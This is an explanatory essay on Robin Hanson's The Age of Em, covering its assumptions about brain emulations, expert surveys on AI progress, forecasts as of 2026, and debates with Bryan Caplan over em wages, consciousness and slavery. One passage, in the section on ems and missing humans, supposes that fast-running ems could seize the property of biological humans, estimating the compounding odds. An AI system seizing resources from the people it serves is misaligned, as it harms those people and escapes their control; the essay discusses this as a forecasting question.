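# Robin Hanson's The Age of Em: premises and methodology

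## The book, its scenario and its starting assumptions

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson forecasts a society in which computer copies of human brains do almost all the work. Each copy, which he calls an em (short for brain emulation), models a particular person's brain closely enough to respond to inputs as that person would. Hanson assumes that ems become cheap before any AI not copied from a human brain can do nearly all human mental work, and he spends little time on whether ems are possible. He then asks what physics, economics and the other social sciences imply about the resulting world.

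Hanson earned master's degrees in physics and philosophy at the University of Chicago, then worked for nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA, much of that time on AI. He later earned a doctorate in social science at the California Institute of Technology, and he teaches economics at George Mason University. He told John Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that he moved to economics because he designed social institutions as a hobby and wanted the contacts and credentials to get his ideas heard.

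Oxford University Press published the hardback on 1 June 2016 and a revised paperback on 5 June 2018. According to the book's website, the paperback has four new sections, 18% more text and 42% more citations. The new preface, which Hanson posted on his blog Overcoming Bias as *Age of Em Paperback*, lists five new sections: Anthropomorphize, Motivation, Slavery, Foom (the idea that one AI might improve itself explosively) and After Ems.

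### What an em is

Hanson's talk *The Age of Em* sets out the three technologies that an em needs. The first is computers that are cheap, fast and highly parallel. The second is a scan of a particular brain with enough spatial and chemical detail to show each cell's location, type and connections. The third is a model, for every type of brain cell, of how the cell takes signals in, changes its internal state and sends signals out. Connecting the cell models in the pattern that the scan recorded should produce a whole that turns the same inputs into the same outputs as the original brain. With hands, eyes, ears and a mouth attached, it could hold a conversation or do a job. Someone would have to persuade it that it was the copy, since its last memory would be of being the human.

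Hanson judged that none of the three technologies (scanning, cell models and computers) was good enough yet, but that all of them plausibly would be within about a century. If signalling depends on fine chemical detail, the cell models will take longer to build, and computing will have to become cheaper still before anyone can afford to run them. Hanson also says that the order in which the technologies arrive matters. If cheap computers come last, people see the transition coming and it is broad. If scanning comes last, they see it coming but it is narrow. If cell models come last, it is narrow and takes people by surprise.

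Hanson usually compares brain emulation to porting software, which means moving a program to a different kind of machine. A programmer can study what the old program does and write a new one that behaves the same way, which requires understanding the original. Or the programmer can write an emulator, software that makes the new computer act like the old one, and run the old program on it unchanged. A person's memories, skills and habits correspond to the old program, the brain's cells to the old machine, and the models of those cells to the emulator. Hanson describes most AI research as an attempt to write the new program.

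In his 1994 article *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson compared emulating a brain to moving a program to another computer. A programmer can do this without knowing how the program works, but must know the language it was written in. An old computer's language is documented in a manual because people designed the machine. Neurons have no such manual, so models of the cells would have to take its place. Horgan asked Hanson why engineers should be able to emulate what scientists cannot explain. Hanson answered that explanation comes in degrees. Researchers partly understand muscle, bone and blood, and engineers have already built working replacements for some of the organs that exchange signals with the brain. Building an em requires knowing how each cell type processes signals, but it doesn't require a theory of why the whole brain thinks. This answers the objection that emulation must wait for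 a complete science of the mind, but it doesn't settle how hard the cell models would be to develop.

### The 1994 article

Hanson described most of the scenario more than twenty years before the book, in *If Uploads Come First*, an article for the magazine *Extropy* that used the older word "upload" for what he now calls an em. Its main premise is that designing intelligence from scratch may be one of the hardest tasks people ever attempt, so that computers match the brain's raw power well before anyone knows how to program them to think. He gave this as his impression after nine years of AI research and noted that many AI researchers disagreed.

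The article's next premise is that researchers learn to model small units of the brain, such as synapses, cells or clusters of cells, without understanding its larger organisation. Hanson argued that a good enough model of each unit should exist, because ordinary physics and biochemistry are finite and local and because brain states are stable against small disturbances, though he granted that it might be hard to find. Because of this ignorance, people cannot greatly modify minds, and human intelligence stays valuable because no program can replace it. Investors therefore have a reason to pay for the first uploads, which would be productive workers. If human-level AI were already on sale, an upload would only be a curiosity.

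The 1994 article's conclusions are similar to the book's. Uploads run at many times human speed and copy themselves, and their numbers can grow as fast as factories can build hardware and lenders can finance it. Wages fall for humans and uploads alike while total wealth rises, and the copies of a few people may fill most jobs. Hanson also worked out a body for a fast upload, which would be about 7 millimetres tall, move some 260 times faster than a human and use about 16 watts, enough to make it glow in air. The book adds an estimate of how fast the economy grows and extends the analysis much further into cities, law, management, religion and romance. The article contains more advice, with Hanson arguing that everyone could do better by accepting uploads, or at worst taxing them, than by trying to delay or segregate them.

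### The working assumptions

The ems-first assumption is that ems arrive before other AI can do nearly all human mental work. In the book, Hanson supports it by saying he judges that other AI will be less than halfway to human ability when ems appear. The rest of the forecast needs further assumptions about what the technology allows and how societies handle it.

| Kind | Assumption | What it is for |
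|---|---|---|
| Technology | Anyone with spare hardware and access to an em can copy it, memories and skills included | Makes workers as quick to produce as machines |
| Technology | Ems run at different speeds, and cost rises roughly in line with speed, from a millionth of human speed to a million times it | Lets Hanson derive careers, city sizes and social rank from the price of speed |
| Technology | An em acts as the original person would in the same situation | Lets him apply research on human workers |
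| Technology | Nobody can usefully reorganise an em's mind beyond small tweaks | Keeps ems recognisably human throughout the em era, the period in which they do most of the world's work |
| Society | Markets are competitive and lightly regulated | Lets him use supply and demand |
| Society | No global authority limits copying | Lets the number of ems grow until wages come close to the cost of running one |

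Hanson does not claim that every starting assumption is likely. In *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, he told Andy Fitch that he looks for his keys under the lamppost, as theorists generally do, meaning that he simplifies until he can reach a definite result. For example, he assumes competitive markets. He also simplifies by describing the em era once its inhabitants have settled into it and saying less about the transition, when people are anxious and do not know where they are heading.

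The limit on editing minds seems the technical assumption most open to challenge. Hanson assumes that an owner can switch an em on or off, copy it, erase it and change its speed, but can do little else. If engineers could freely recombine the parts of different minds, ems would soon stop resembling people, and evidence about people would stop applying to them. Tom West, a reader commenting on a review of the book at the economics site Econlib, could not imagine researchers emulating a whole brain without learning vastly more about its components, especially once they had an endless supply of ems to experiment on. He suggested they might remove self-awareness and keep the intellect. Hanson replied that nobody knows of a part of the brain for self-awareness that one could remove while the rest kept working. This answers West's example but not his general point. The shortness of the em era does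 not help the assumption much either, because researchers who were themselves fast ems would experience a very long time in which to study the problem.

Bryan Caplan, an economist and Hanson's colleague at George Mason, wrote that review. He attacked a different assumption, that ems act like ordinary people. Even if each em behaves like its original, he argued, employers choose whom to scan, and he expected them to choose "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. Hanson replied that the most productive people he knows are nothing like that, and challenged Caplan to check five random pages of the book. *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, a post on Overcoming Bias, reports that Caplan judged Hanson about 80% wrong. By Hanson's own count, Caplan had properly assessed 19 claims and rejected 12, six of them because he expected robot-like ems. In that small sample, about a third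 of the details depend on who is scanned.

Unlike the technical assumptions, the social ones are something people could deliberately make false. Hanson accepts this. In his talk he presents the forecast as what would happen if people did the least to avoid it, and tells the audience to change it if they don't like it. But he thinks limiting the number of ems would take something close to a world government, able to see what every computer was running. He calls that possible but dangerous, and doubts that the capacity would exist in time.

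### The world that results

Most ems live in a few hot, dense cities, packed with computer hardware and cooling pipes, and work in virtual offices. A typical em is a kilo-em, running at 1,000 times human speed, and is a copy of one of the few hundred most productive humans. It works for most of its waking hours at a near-subsistence wage, only a few times the cost of the hardware, energy and cooling that keep it running. Virtual reality still makes comfort cheap, and the em doesn't suffer hunger, disease or grime. Many ems exist for a single short task and then end, or retire to a slower speed. The economy doubles about once a month, and the em era may be over in a year or two of calendar time. Humans live well away from the em cities. They can no longer earn wages, so they live on their investments, which grow quickly. Hanson says that humans who own nothing and have no insurance or share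 in other people's wealth starve.

### Ems as people, and the missing humans

Hanson mostly describes this world without recommending it. He told Fitch that his job is to say what is likely to happen. In the preface he posted on Overcoming Bias, he explains that if he declared his love or hatred of the em world, critics could say he had bent the analysis to fit. He also claims there at least a 5% chance that something like ems will come first and that his analysis will be mostly right about what happens then. But in a late chapter of the book he judges that the em world does well by utilitarian standards, because so many of its inhabitants find their lives worth living, and he suggests policies such as faster research on cell models. Caplan complains that Hanson paints the em era in a favourable light and retreats to pure description when challenged. That chapter gives the complaint some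 basis, though Hanson's forecast could be accurate however he feels about the em world.

Hanson also sets aside whether ems are conscious and whether a copy of you would be you. His forecasts don't require answers to these questions, because wages and city sizes depend on what ems do, and an em by definition does what its original would do, whether or not it feels anything.

Caplan, who doubts that simulations are conscious, thinks that Hanson only pretends to avoid the question. Writing at Econlib (2016), he argued that an author with no view on whether ems are people would have given about half the book to biological humans, and that Hanson gave them "more like 2%". He also objected to Hanson's habit of calling ems the reader's descendants, a word that he and, he believes, almost everyone else would use only for biological humans.

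Hanson replies in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan on Age of Em* that these complaints are about language and emphasis. He says he applies human and social science to ems throughout, and that the book would be unreadable if he replaced "people" with a careful disclaimer every time. He also says that very little happens to humans during the em era, so giving them and ems equal treatment would have made the book very short. Caplan calls this explanation bizarre in Bet On It's *The Age of Em: Reply to Robin*, because on Hanson's own account humans become fabulously rich people of leisure almost overnight. Caplan asks how happy they are, how many children they have, and what becomes of their politics, religion and contests for status.

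Caplan makes the stronger case in this exchange. Hanson is right that a year or two is too short for birth rates or religions to change much. But if human capital doubles every month along with the economy, as Hanson supposes in his talk, it grows about four-thousandfold in a year. Caplan also asks whether the humans survive. Ems live through millennia in one human year, so even a 0.5% chance per em generation that they seize human property compounds to around 40% in a year. Hanson did not dispute the arithmetic, but replied that he had offered a reasonable hope, not a guarantee. He argued that ems might leave humans in peace, as workers today leave retirees in peace, because both groups depend on the same legal and financial institutions.

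Hanson gave Fitch another defence of his emphasis. Farming families on the eve of the industrial revolution, he argued, could have lamented that their children would end up on the margins, or sent them to the city to join the new economy. He thinks readers who count ems among their descendants have the same choice. The comparison works only if ems are people. Replying in the comments at Econlib (2016), Hanson rejected the belief that only creatures made of the right atoms are conscious or have moral value, calling it "a bizarrely numerological moral theory". Caplan holds, in Bet On It's *Is It Really Conscious?*, that any evaluation of such a future depends on whether ems are conscious, because talk of the welfare of machines that feel nothing is nonsense. His objection does not affect the forecast of em behaviour, but it does affect the utilitarian verdict, which counts the lives of ems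 as worth living and so requires them to be conscious.

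## Would emulations come first? Expert estimates and observed progress

The ems-first assumption combines two estimates. Hanson expects ems within about a century, and he expects other AI to be less than halfway to human level when they arrive. Either estimate could be wrong while the other is right. Ems could take three centuries and still come first if other AI took five, or they could arrive within a century, when most jobs were already automated. The forecast depends on the order, so Hanson needs to estimate how fast each technology is progressing. For other AI, he relied mainly on a question he asked researchers himself.

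### Hanson's survey

In 2012, nearly twenty years after leaving AI research, Hanson presented a paper at an AI conference on probabilistic methods and began to wonder how much the field had changed. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he asked what fraction of the distance between a field's abilities twenty years earlier and human-level ability had since been covered. He guessed 5–10% for the areas he knew best, with no noticeable acceleration. A few others at the conference with twenty years in the field roughly agreed.

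Until 2017 he went on asking researchers he met at workshops, talks and private events, and added their answers to the post. He wanted them to judge each field as people had conceived it twenty years earlier, because anyone looking back can pick out areas that happened to do well. AI Impacts, a group that studies forecasts about AI, tabulated the replies in *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014), which it later updated. These are most of them:

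| Year | Researcher | Field | Distance covered in 20 years | Change of pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | None |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | None |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | Not given |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | Not given |
| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | Not given |
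| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster |
| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early human vision | 5% | Slower |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower |
| 2015 | David Kelley | Big data analysis | 5% | Faster |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Faster |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | Faster |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | Not given |

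At a constant rate, a field that has covered 10% of the distance to human level in twenty years needs another 180 years, and one that has covered 5% needs another 380. Hanson concluded in the post that human-level AI was probably at least a century away at current rates, and perhaps a great many centuries. In the book he estimates that half of the subfields would take two to four centuries to reach human level, and that a broadly capable AI would take longer because it would probably need most subfields to get there.

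These figures depend heavily on the assumption of a constant rate. Suppose a field covered 5% in the last twenty years and doubles its pace every twenty years. It then covers another 10%, 20% and 40% in the next three twenty-year periods, reaching 75% after sixty years. The last quarter takes about six more years, for a total wait of about 66 years instead of the 380 implied by a constant rate.

About 15 people answered, all of them researchers Hanson happened to meet. Their fields together don't cover everything a mind does, and at least one answer may not concern AI, since Meese studies human vision. The survey is reasonable evidence that experienced researchers in the early 2010s felt far from human level and mostly did not feel that progress was speeding up. It is much weaker evidence about dates, because nobody had seen human-level AI and so nobody could measure how far away it was.

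AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (2020) compares the answers Hanson collected with those of 107 machine learning researchers who answered a similar question in 2016. When both sets are extrapolated in the same way and counted from 2020, Hanson's sample gives a median of 372 years to human-level AI (HLAI), and the larger sample gives 36. Hanson attributed the gap to asking only people with at least twenty years in their field. AI Impacts found that the eight such people in the 2016 survey gave a median of 142 years, while those with less than ten years' experience gave 24, so experience accounts for part of the gap. But veterans may give longer estimates simply because their twenty years include a slow decade that newcomers did not see.

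Hanson's own list contains a hint of this. Nobody he asked before 2014 reported acceleration. Of the four people he added from mid-2015 onwards, three (Kelley, Kautz and Legault) did, and all three placed it within the previous five years, when large neural networks began to dominate the field.

### What the extrapolation implies about computing

A later criticism is that "current rates" of progress may depend on growth in computing power. The computing power available to AI researchers grew roughly a thousandfold over the twenty years that the first respondents were looking back on. If progress keeps its pace only while computing grows that fast, 372 more years of progress at current rates would require 372 more years of such growth.

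A 372-year wait for human-level AI would imply an implausible amount of computing. If the price of computing kept falling tenfold every 7.7 years, as it has in the past, and budgets grew with the world economy at 3.5% a year, then after 372 years a dollar would buy about 10⁴⁸ times as much computing and budgets would be more than 10⁵ times larger. The largest training run could then use at least 10⁵³ times as much computing, though physical limits would stop the growth long before that. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train, so the extrapolation puts human-level AI at around 10⁷⁶ operations, far more than any plausible estimate of the computing that evolution needed to produce human brains.

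The problem is probably what people mean by a percentage of the distance. One dollar growing at 10% a year takes about 217 years to reach a billion dollars, but only 24 more to reach ten billion. At one billion, it is 10% of the way to ten billion, and a linear extrapolation would predict nearly two thousand more years. If AI progress compounds in the same way, most of the visible progress will come at the end.

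One can resist this conclusion by denying that computing is the bottleneck. Researchers with unlimited hardware might still not know what to program, and in 2012 that was a respectable view. But it is hard for Hanson to hold, because he has suggested that better algorithms come largely from better hardware, which lets researchers try ideas that used to require too much computing. He also measures the remaining progress in doublings of the economy. Three centuries at today's pace is about twenty doublings. If ems appeared halfway through, the remaining ten would take only ten months in an economy that doubled every month. So he already accepts the criticism's premise that progress depends more on inputs than on elapsed time.

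Some of the answers themselves now look less plausible. Mitchell gave 5% for analogical reasoning, where she had studied letter-string puzzles (if *abc* becomes *abd*, what does *ijk* become?). In an informal trial in the early 2020s, a general-purpose language model solved nine out of ten such puzzles. Cardie's 20% for language seemed generous in 2013, but by 2023 it was becoming hard to name a language task on which the best models did worse than people.

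### Alexander's objections

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, in *Book Review* (2016), warmly recommended *The Age of Em* but thought its case against early AI was weak. According to Alexander, Hanson concedes that AI researchers usually expect human-level AI in less than fifty years, sooner than he expects ems, but sets aside published surveys of hundreds of researchers in favour of his own conversations. Alexander also found no sign that Hanson had asked any neuroscientists when brain scanning and simulation would be ready. Hanson calls a century plausible and cites a few enthusiastic futurists.

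In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from September 2019, Hanson explained why he distrusts the big surveys. Researchers give much longer times for most people losing their jobs than for computers being able to do almost everything, about twice as long by his recollection, though the two answers should be close. He thinks people become overconfident when they reason about something abstract and distant, and he would rather rely on people who have spent decades on messy, specific problems and can list the simplifications behind an impressive demonstration.

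The inconsistency Hanson describes is real, but his own question also concerns an abstract and distant goal. Pointing out the inconsistency also doesn't answer the other half of Alexander's complaint. If direct estimates from AI researchers are unreliable, so are futurists' estimates for brain scanning, and Hanson could have asked neuroscientists how far they had come in twenty years. In the book's argument, he compares a pessimistic measurement of one technology with an optimistic guess about the other.

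Alexander also expected AI research to speed up, because a richer world would spend more on it. Hanson argues in the book that extra research funding usually yields much less than proportional progress, citing a 2011 paper by Alston and colleagues. Alexander found that the paper studied government spending on farm research and crop productivity. It did not cover other fields or private funding, which he says usually has a larger effect. Diminishing returns are common enough that Hanson may be right about the general tendency, but progress could still speed up if spending grows fast enough.

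Alexander also argues from the history of engineering. People built cars from the physics of combustion rather than by imitating muscle proteins, the first aeroplane did not flap its wings, and power stations run on coal and uranium instead of the chemistry of cells. In each case the artificial version arrived before anyone understood the biology well enough to copy it, and Alexander expects the same for intelligence.

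Hanson uses his porting comparison and his example of engineered organ replacements to address this. But the organ example seems to favour Alexander. Engineers built artificial hearts by working out what the heart does and finding another way to pump blood, not by modelling each type of heart cell and wiring the models together. AI researchers likewise try to work out what the brain does and find another way to do it.

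In his last objection, Alexander compared progress in emulation and AI as of 2016. Researchers on OpenWorm, a project to simulate a roundworm with only a few hundred neurons, were reluctant to claim that their model behaved much like the animal. A $1.3 billion attempt to simulate a small part of a rat's brain had become a notorious failure, partly for political reasons. Meanwhile, AI programs could beat chess grandmasters.

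In his reply, *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson described the scenario's likelihood as an auxiliary topic on which he claims less expertise. He said his subject was what would happen if cheap ems were the next great change. He spent the rest of the reply on whether em lives are worth having and did not answer the arguments about timing.

### Could ems arrive second and still matter?

A few years later Hanson offered a different defence, which depends less on whether emulations come first. He argued that an old technology survives longer when it has varied uses and when the new one is a collection of many different things. Asphalt has replaced gravel for nearly all traffic in rich countries, but people still walk despite having cars and wear wool despite having synthetic fibres. Mental work and software are both extremely varied, so Hanson expected computers to take over jobs gradually, with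 human brains still doing many of them for a long time.

Human minds run on biological hardware that hardly improves, while computers get cheaper every year, so machines might eventually outcompete people at almost every job on cost alone. Ems would not have this handicap, because they would run on the same hardware as the machines they compete with. Since ems would soon be much cheaper than human workers, Hanson thought they would win back many jobs that people had recently lost to machines.

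He argued that they could keep those jobs because brains and software are built differently. Programmers build software from separate modules, which keeps it small and quick to write but makes it decay as people modify it. Evolution produced brains that are highly integrated and good at abstraction, and he thought ordinary software would need unrealistically large investments to match brains at what they do best. He wrote that the book would still be a fairly good guide even if ems earned only 10% of world income soon after they appeared.

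This relaxes the ems-first assumption considerably. Other AI can now arrive earlier and do most of the world's work, as long as brains remain better at a large enough share of it. The argument fails if some AI becomes cheaper and better at nearly everything before ems exist. Hanson considered whether a single team might bring this about by finding the key insight and building a machine that outdoes every other system in the world. He called the idea "pretty crazy", because innovation almost always comes in small steps. In the 2019 interview he supported this with evidence that no field gets most of its citations from a few papers, and that locomotives became faster and more efficient without any one jump much larger than the rest.

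AI has since developed in a way that fits neither of his two cases. Progress came through many improvements at several competing companies, not from one team getting far ahead with a secret, but it produced general models rather than a collection of specialised tools. The same kind of model writes code, translates, answers medical questions and does mathematics, and a company can improve all of these at once by training a bigger or better one. Such a model is a single trained network, not a set of modules that programmers wrote separately, so Hanson's contrast between integrated brains and modular software doesn't obviously apply to it. He may still be right that brains keep some advantage, but he needs a new reason why they would.

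### The odds Hanson gives

In the book, Hanson says he expects his analysis to usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold. He gives a lower figure when the assumptions aren't granted. Alexander, reviewing the 2016 hardback, quotes this figure as at least 10%, but Hanson later quotes it as at least 5%, as in the preface to the 2018 paperback. He probably lowered it between editions.

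If the analysis were useful only when the assumptions hold, dividing the second figure by the first would give the probability that they hold, which is about a third on the hardback's numbers and a sixth on the later ones. This is only a rough guide to what Hanson believed, because both figures are lower bounds and the true ratio could be higher or lower. The key assumptions also include competitive markets and limits on editing minds, so the assumption that ems come first is at least as probable as the whole set. Still, Hanson is unlikely to have chosen these numbers if he thought ems were very likely to come first.

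After working out his argument about jobs, Hanson raised the unconditional figure to 80% and offered to bet at even odds. But he had also changed the claim to this: ems will earn more than a certain share of world income at some point within a certain number of economic doublings after they become as cheap as the median human worker, and the book will be a useful guide to that period. He did not specify the share or the number of doublings. The new claim doesn't cover when ems arrive or what comes before them, so the jump from 5% to 80% does not mean that he became sixteen times more confident in the original premise.

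### The two technologies in late 2026

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive moved earlier repeatedly during 2026. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. He defines this as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites surveys in which employees of the AI company Anthropic estimated the speed-up in their coding at 1.25 times and, seven months later, at 4 times. The forecasters suspect that employees overestimate the speed-up, but this bias would have to grow quickly to explain the trend. By November, all of the group's forecasters thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people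 deliberately slowed development a great deal.

AI has gone further in mathematics than in coding. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, quotes the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who no longer expects that anyone will ever need him to prove a theorem. Aaronson adds that he still does physical chores such as unloading the dishwasher. AI also has gaps in non-physical work, and 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) notes that it still struggles to run a business.

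Brain emulation has also advanced, but it started much further behind. In 2024 researchers published a wiring diagram of the whole brain of an adult fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has some 86 billion, or roughly 600,000 times as many, and nobody has scanned one in that detail. An em also needs cell models, which a wiring diagram does not supply. Researchers published the roundworm's wiring in 1986, and thirty years later the OpenWorm team still could not claim a convincing simulation of the worm.

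Hanson's assumption that ems would come first has held up poorly. Nobody can strictly refute the claim "less than halfway to human level", because it has no agreed scale, and AI has not yet reached the point of doing nearly all human mental work. Ems could still come first if AI stalled for several decades while neuroscience continued, but that scenario, which Hanson treated as the natural one, now looks unusual. AI might also bring ems sooner by doing the neuroscience. Hanson could then be right about the century in which ems arrive but wrong about the order, since the AI doing the research would have come first.

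Hanson has revised his views slowly. When GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were in the news, he put his median date for human-level AI at about 2150 in *When will computers be smarter than humans?* and offered to bet that it would not come within thirty years. He guessed that emulations were "a bit more likely" than language models to reach that level first. He was patient because impressive demonstrations had appeared every decade since 1950, including those that drew him into the field in 1983. He preferred to watch AI's share of what the world pays for work, which was tiny and rising very slowly. That measure was sensible, but it has started to count against his forecast. 80,000 Hours lists exploding AI revenue first in its account of why forecasts shortened.

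In a 2026 interview for Info-Tech's *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, Hanson said that ems are "not obviously" the first kind of human-level AI we will get, though he still sees a substantial chance of it. He has also come to fear, and perhaps expect, that the em future will come later than he had hoped. He worries that a few large cultures have replaced the many small ones that used to compete, so that harmful norms no longer get weeded out, and that our civilisation will peak and decline before it can build ems. He does not blame language models for the delay. Such a decline would delay other AI as well, and it gives no reason to think that ems would be ahead when progress resumed. He now defends the book more modestly, arguing that if the future deserves a hundred books, one of them can be about a scenario with a 1% chance.

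## How standard theory yields a detailed forecast, and how such forecasts have fared

To forecast wages, cities and marriage in the em scenario, Hanson starts with one technology, cheap brain emulation, and his working assumptions about copying, speed and markets. He then applies widely accepted results from each science to a world with that technology. Where theory leaves a choice open, he picks the most likely value or, if none stands out, the one that makes the next step simplest to analyse. Finally, he checks the parts against one another and tries to fit them into a consistent picture, which he calls the baseline scenario.

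Hanson's passage on rest breaks, which Alexander quotes in *Book Review*, is a small example of the method. In studies of today's workers, mental performance falls by about 0.1% per minute of work and recovers by about 1% per minute of rest. An em has its original's brain, so Hanson infers that it must rest for about a tenth of its working day, with an hour or two between breaks. But an employer can copy a rested em, give the copy one task, and end the copy before it tires. Hanson therefore expects many em tasks to take about an hour.

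When Hanson has no good theory of a human practice, he assumes it will continue. He told Fitch that people swear today, so ems will probably swear too, whatever the reasons for swearing. He compared his work to that of economic historians, who also use theory to fill gaps in their documents, though he has fewer facts to work from.

### Why one detailed scenario

Professional futurists often write a few contrasting scenarios that together cover a wide range of outcomes. Hanson says that describing one scenario in full seems "taboo" among them. Baum (2017) doubts this in his review in *Futures*, *The Social Science of Computerized Brains*, because the futurists he knows are open to many approaches.

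Hanson has two reasons for his choice. First, he cannot work out how ems save, retire or choose where to live until he has settled roughly what they earn. Second, he distrusts abstract thinking about distant things. He argues that concrete detail makes people attend more to practical constraints and less to moral principles. He wanted his description to read less like a comic book and more like a history text or a business casebook.

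In *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote a 2008 roadmap for brain emulation, describes Hanson's baseline scenario as the centre of a cluster of similar futures. Other analysts can vary one assumption and see what else changes. Sandberg suggests looking for the smallest change that would overturn the whole scenario.

### The contract lawyer

Hanson's wage forecast goes back to the 1994 article, in which he imagined an upload who works as a contract lawyer. She doesn't care whether more people like her exist, and someone offers to pay for a copy. She will keep her job, her spouse and her paintings, and the copy will start with nothing. She agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, which depends on whether its pay would cover some minimum standard of living. If lawyers earn far more than that, nobody else needs to pay for the copy, because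 it can borrow the price of its computer brain and body, repay the loan out of its wages and still be glad to exist.

The same reasoning applies to each further copy. Each new lawyer pushes pay down a little, and the copying stops only when pay reaches the lowest she would accept for a copy. Most uploads might refuse to copy themselves at such pay, but that makes little difference, because the few who agree can fill the whole market.

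Some invented figures show the size of the effect. Suppose lawyers now earn $400 a day, and an em lawyer who costs $10 a day to run, including hardware, will make copies of herself as long as each can earn $40. Suppose also that the elasticity of demand is 1.5, so a 1% fall in pay leads clients to hire about 1.5% more lawyers. When pay falls tenfold to $40, hiring rises by a factor of 10^1.5, or about 32, and clients spend about 3.2 times as much on lawyers as before. Nearly all the lawyers are then copies of one woman, and human lawyers must accept $40 a day or leave the profession.

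Pay per lawyer would end at $40 whatever the elasticity, but total pay would not always rise. With an elasticity of 0.5, hiring would only triple and total pay would fall by about two-thirds. In the book, Hanson expects wages to take a larger share of world income in the em era than they do now, which requires demand for em labour to respond strongly to its price.

The argument also depends on competition. If the lawyer's copies all agreed to limit their numbers, they would gain most on these figures by holding pay at $120, three times their minimum. Hanson saw this possibility in 1994 and assumed there would be too many willing uploads for them to conspire. In the book, he expects that by the time firms have scanned 1,000 people whose ems compete for jobs and found 1,000 useful mind tweaks, almost all wages will be within about four times the cost of renting the hardware and its utilities.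 The invented $40 is exactly at that limit. Pairing each person with any one of the tweaks would give a million different candidates for any job, so few jobs would have only one suitable supplier.

Hanson did not expect wages to fall instantly. Most people learn a job by working alongside others, and early uploads without good bodies would threaten programmers sooner than janitors. But a trade with no trained uploads would be safe only for a while, since a copy could borrow money to learn it. Few productive people today would accept near-subsistence pay, but Hanson argued that copying would select for the few who would. Lenders would look for capable people who value life even when it is hard, because they are most likely to repay.

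### Which forecasts need human minds

This derivation hardly depends on the lawyer's personality. A program that did her job equally well and that anyone could copy cheaply would also drive pay down, perhaps to $10, since it would have no minimum pay of its own. Sandberg thinks the economic argument applies to both ems and other AI. Many of Hanson's other forecasts would not hold if such programs replaced ems.

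| Forecast | What Hanson infers it from | Does it need human-like minds? |
|---|---|---|
| Wages fall close to running cost | Supply and demand with cheap copies | No |
| Employers train one worker and then copy it | The cost of training, spread over many copies | No |
| Most workers are in a few dense cities | Signal delays, and the gains people get today from working close together | Partly |
| Most workers have lived 50 subjective years or more | The ages at which people do their best work | Yes |
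| Workers tend to be married, religious, conscientious and early risers | The traits of productive people today | Yes |
| Romance and lasting couples persist | Desires that ems inherit from their originals | Yes |

In *Hanson's Predictions*, Bryan Caplan checked five random pages of the book. He accepted that firms with highly productive teams would copy them and quickly displace weaker firms, and that few humans could compete with ems for wages. He rejected most of what Hanson wrote about identity and social life. He saw no reason for ems to form clans, Hanson's word for all the copies of one person, and he expected ems to have little personality in the human sense. In another post, he called talk of their love lives and religiosity "silly".

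### Docile copies and coercion

Caplan starts from his point that employers choose whom to scan. In a post on slavery, Caplan (2016) added that most people will not see ems as human, so the law will not protect them, and that the humans who make the first ems will decide what conditions they wake up in. Self-interest then favours slavery as long as owners can tell how much a worker is able to produce, and Caplan thinks copying lets them find out. An owner can make a few dozen copies, give them life-or-death reasons to excel, record what they achieve, and threaten every later copy with pain if it does worse.

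Caplan told Hanson that past slave owners often used rewards as well as threats because they didn't know how much each slave could achieve. An owner who threatened to kill everyone below the 90th percentile of output would have to kill nine slaves out of ten. An owner of copies of one person knows that if one copy has met a target, the others can too.

Hanson answered at Overcoming Bias that threats of pain seem to work only for the most routine physical labour. He said that employers who need creativity, care or initiative use other incentives, and that nobody thinks torture would get more out of the few hundred most productive people alive. Caplan objected that the research behind this claim covers workers who are free to quit. His counterexample was Stalin's nuclear scientists, who could not leave, feared execution and built a bomb quickly.

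Caplan is right that studies of free workers can't show what terror would achieve with captives, since free workers can leave an employer who hurts them. But his example weakens his other claim, that ems would be robot-like. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, later became the country's best-known dissident. If an owner can get such work out of people like Sakharov, ems may be slaves and still have strong personalities. Caplan (2016) expects owners to prefer docile workers because they need less coercion, and notes that slave owners sent rebels to "breakers". But he would also have to show that docile people are the best at complex work, and Hanson complains that he cites no research on this.

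Hanson read some of the economics of slavery, and in *The Future of Slavery* he distinguishes two ways of controlling slaves. Full control enforced by pain suited rowing galleys and picking cotton. Looser arrangements, which owners used more for complex jobs, left slaves some discretion and part of their earnings. Since most em jobs are complex, he thinks ordinary debt would serve employers about as well as slavery.

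He also argues in the book that low wages remove most of the profit from owning slaves. In the lawyer example, enslaving a worker saves $390 a day at the old wage and only $30 at the new one. But $30 is still three-quarters of the new wage, and a firm that paid a quarter of what its rivals paid for labour would have a large advantage if its slaves worked as well as free workers. So Hanson's case depends mostly on his claim that slavery hurts motivation.

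Hanson's quick reading of the history also contained mistakes, according to the economic historian Bradley Hansen (2016) in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*. One passage that Bradley Hansen discusses includes an estimate that slaves made up about 10% of the population of the Roman Empire and the US South, but in the 1860 census they were about a third of the population of the slave states. The error doesn't affect the argument about complex jobs, but it shows how easily an author who borrows from dozens of fields can make mistakes.

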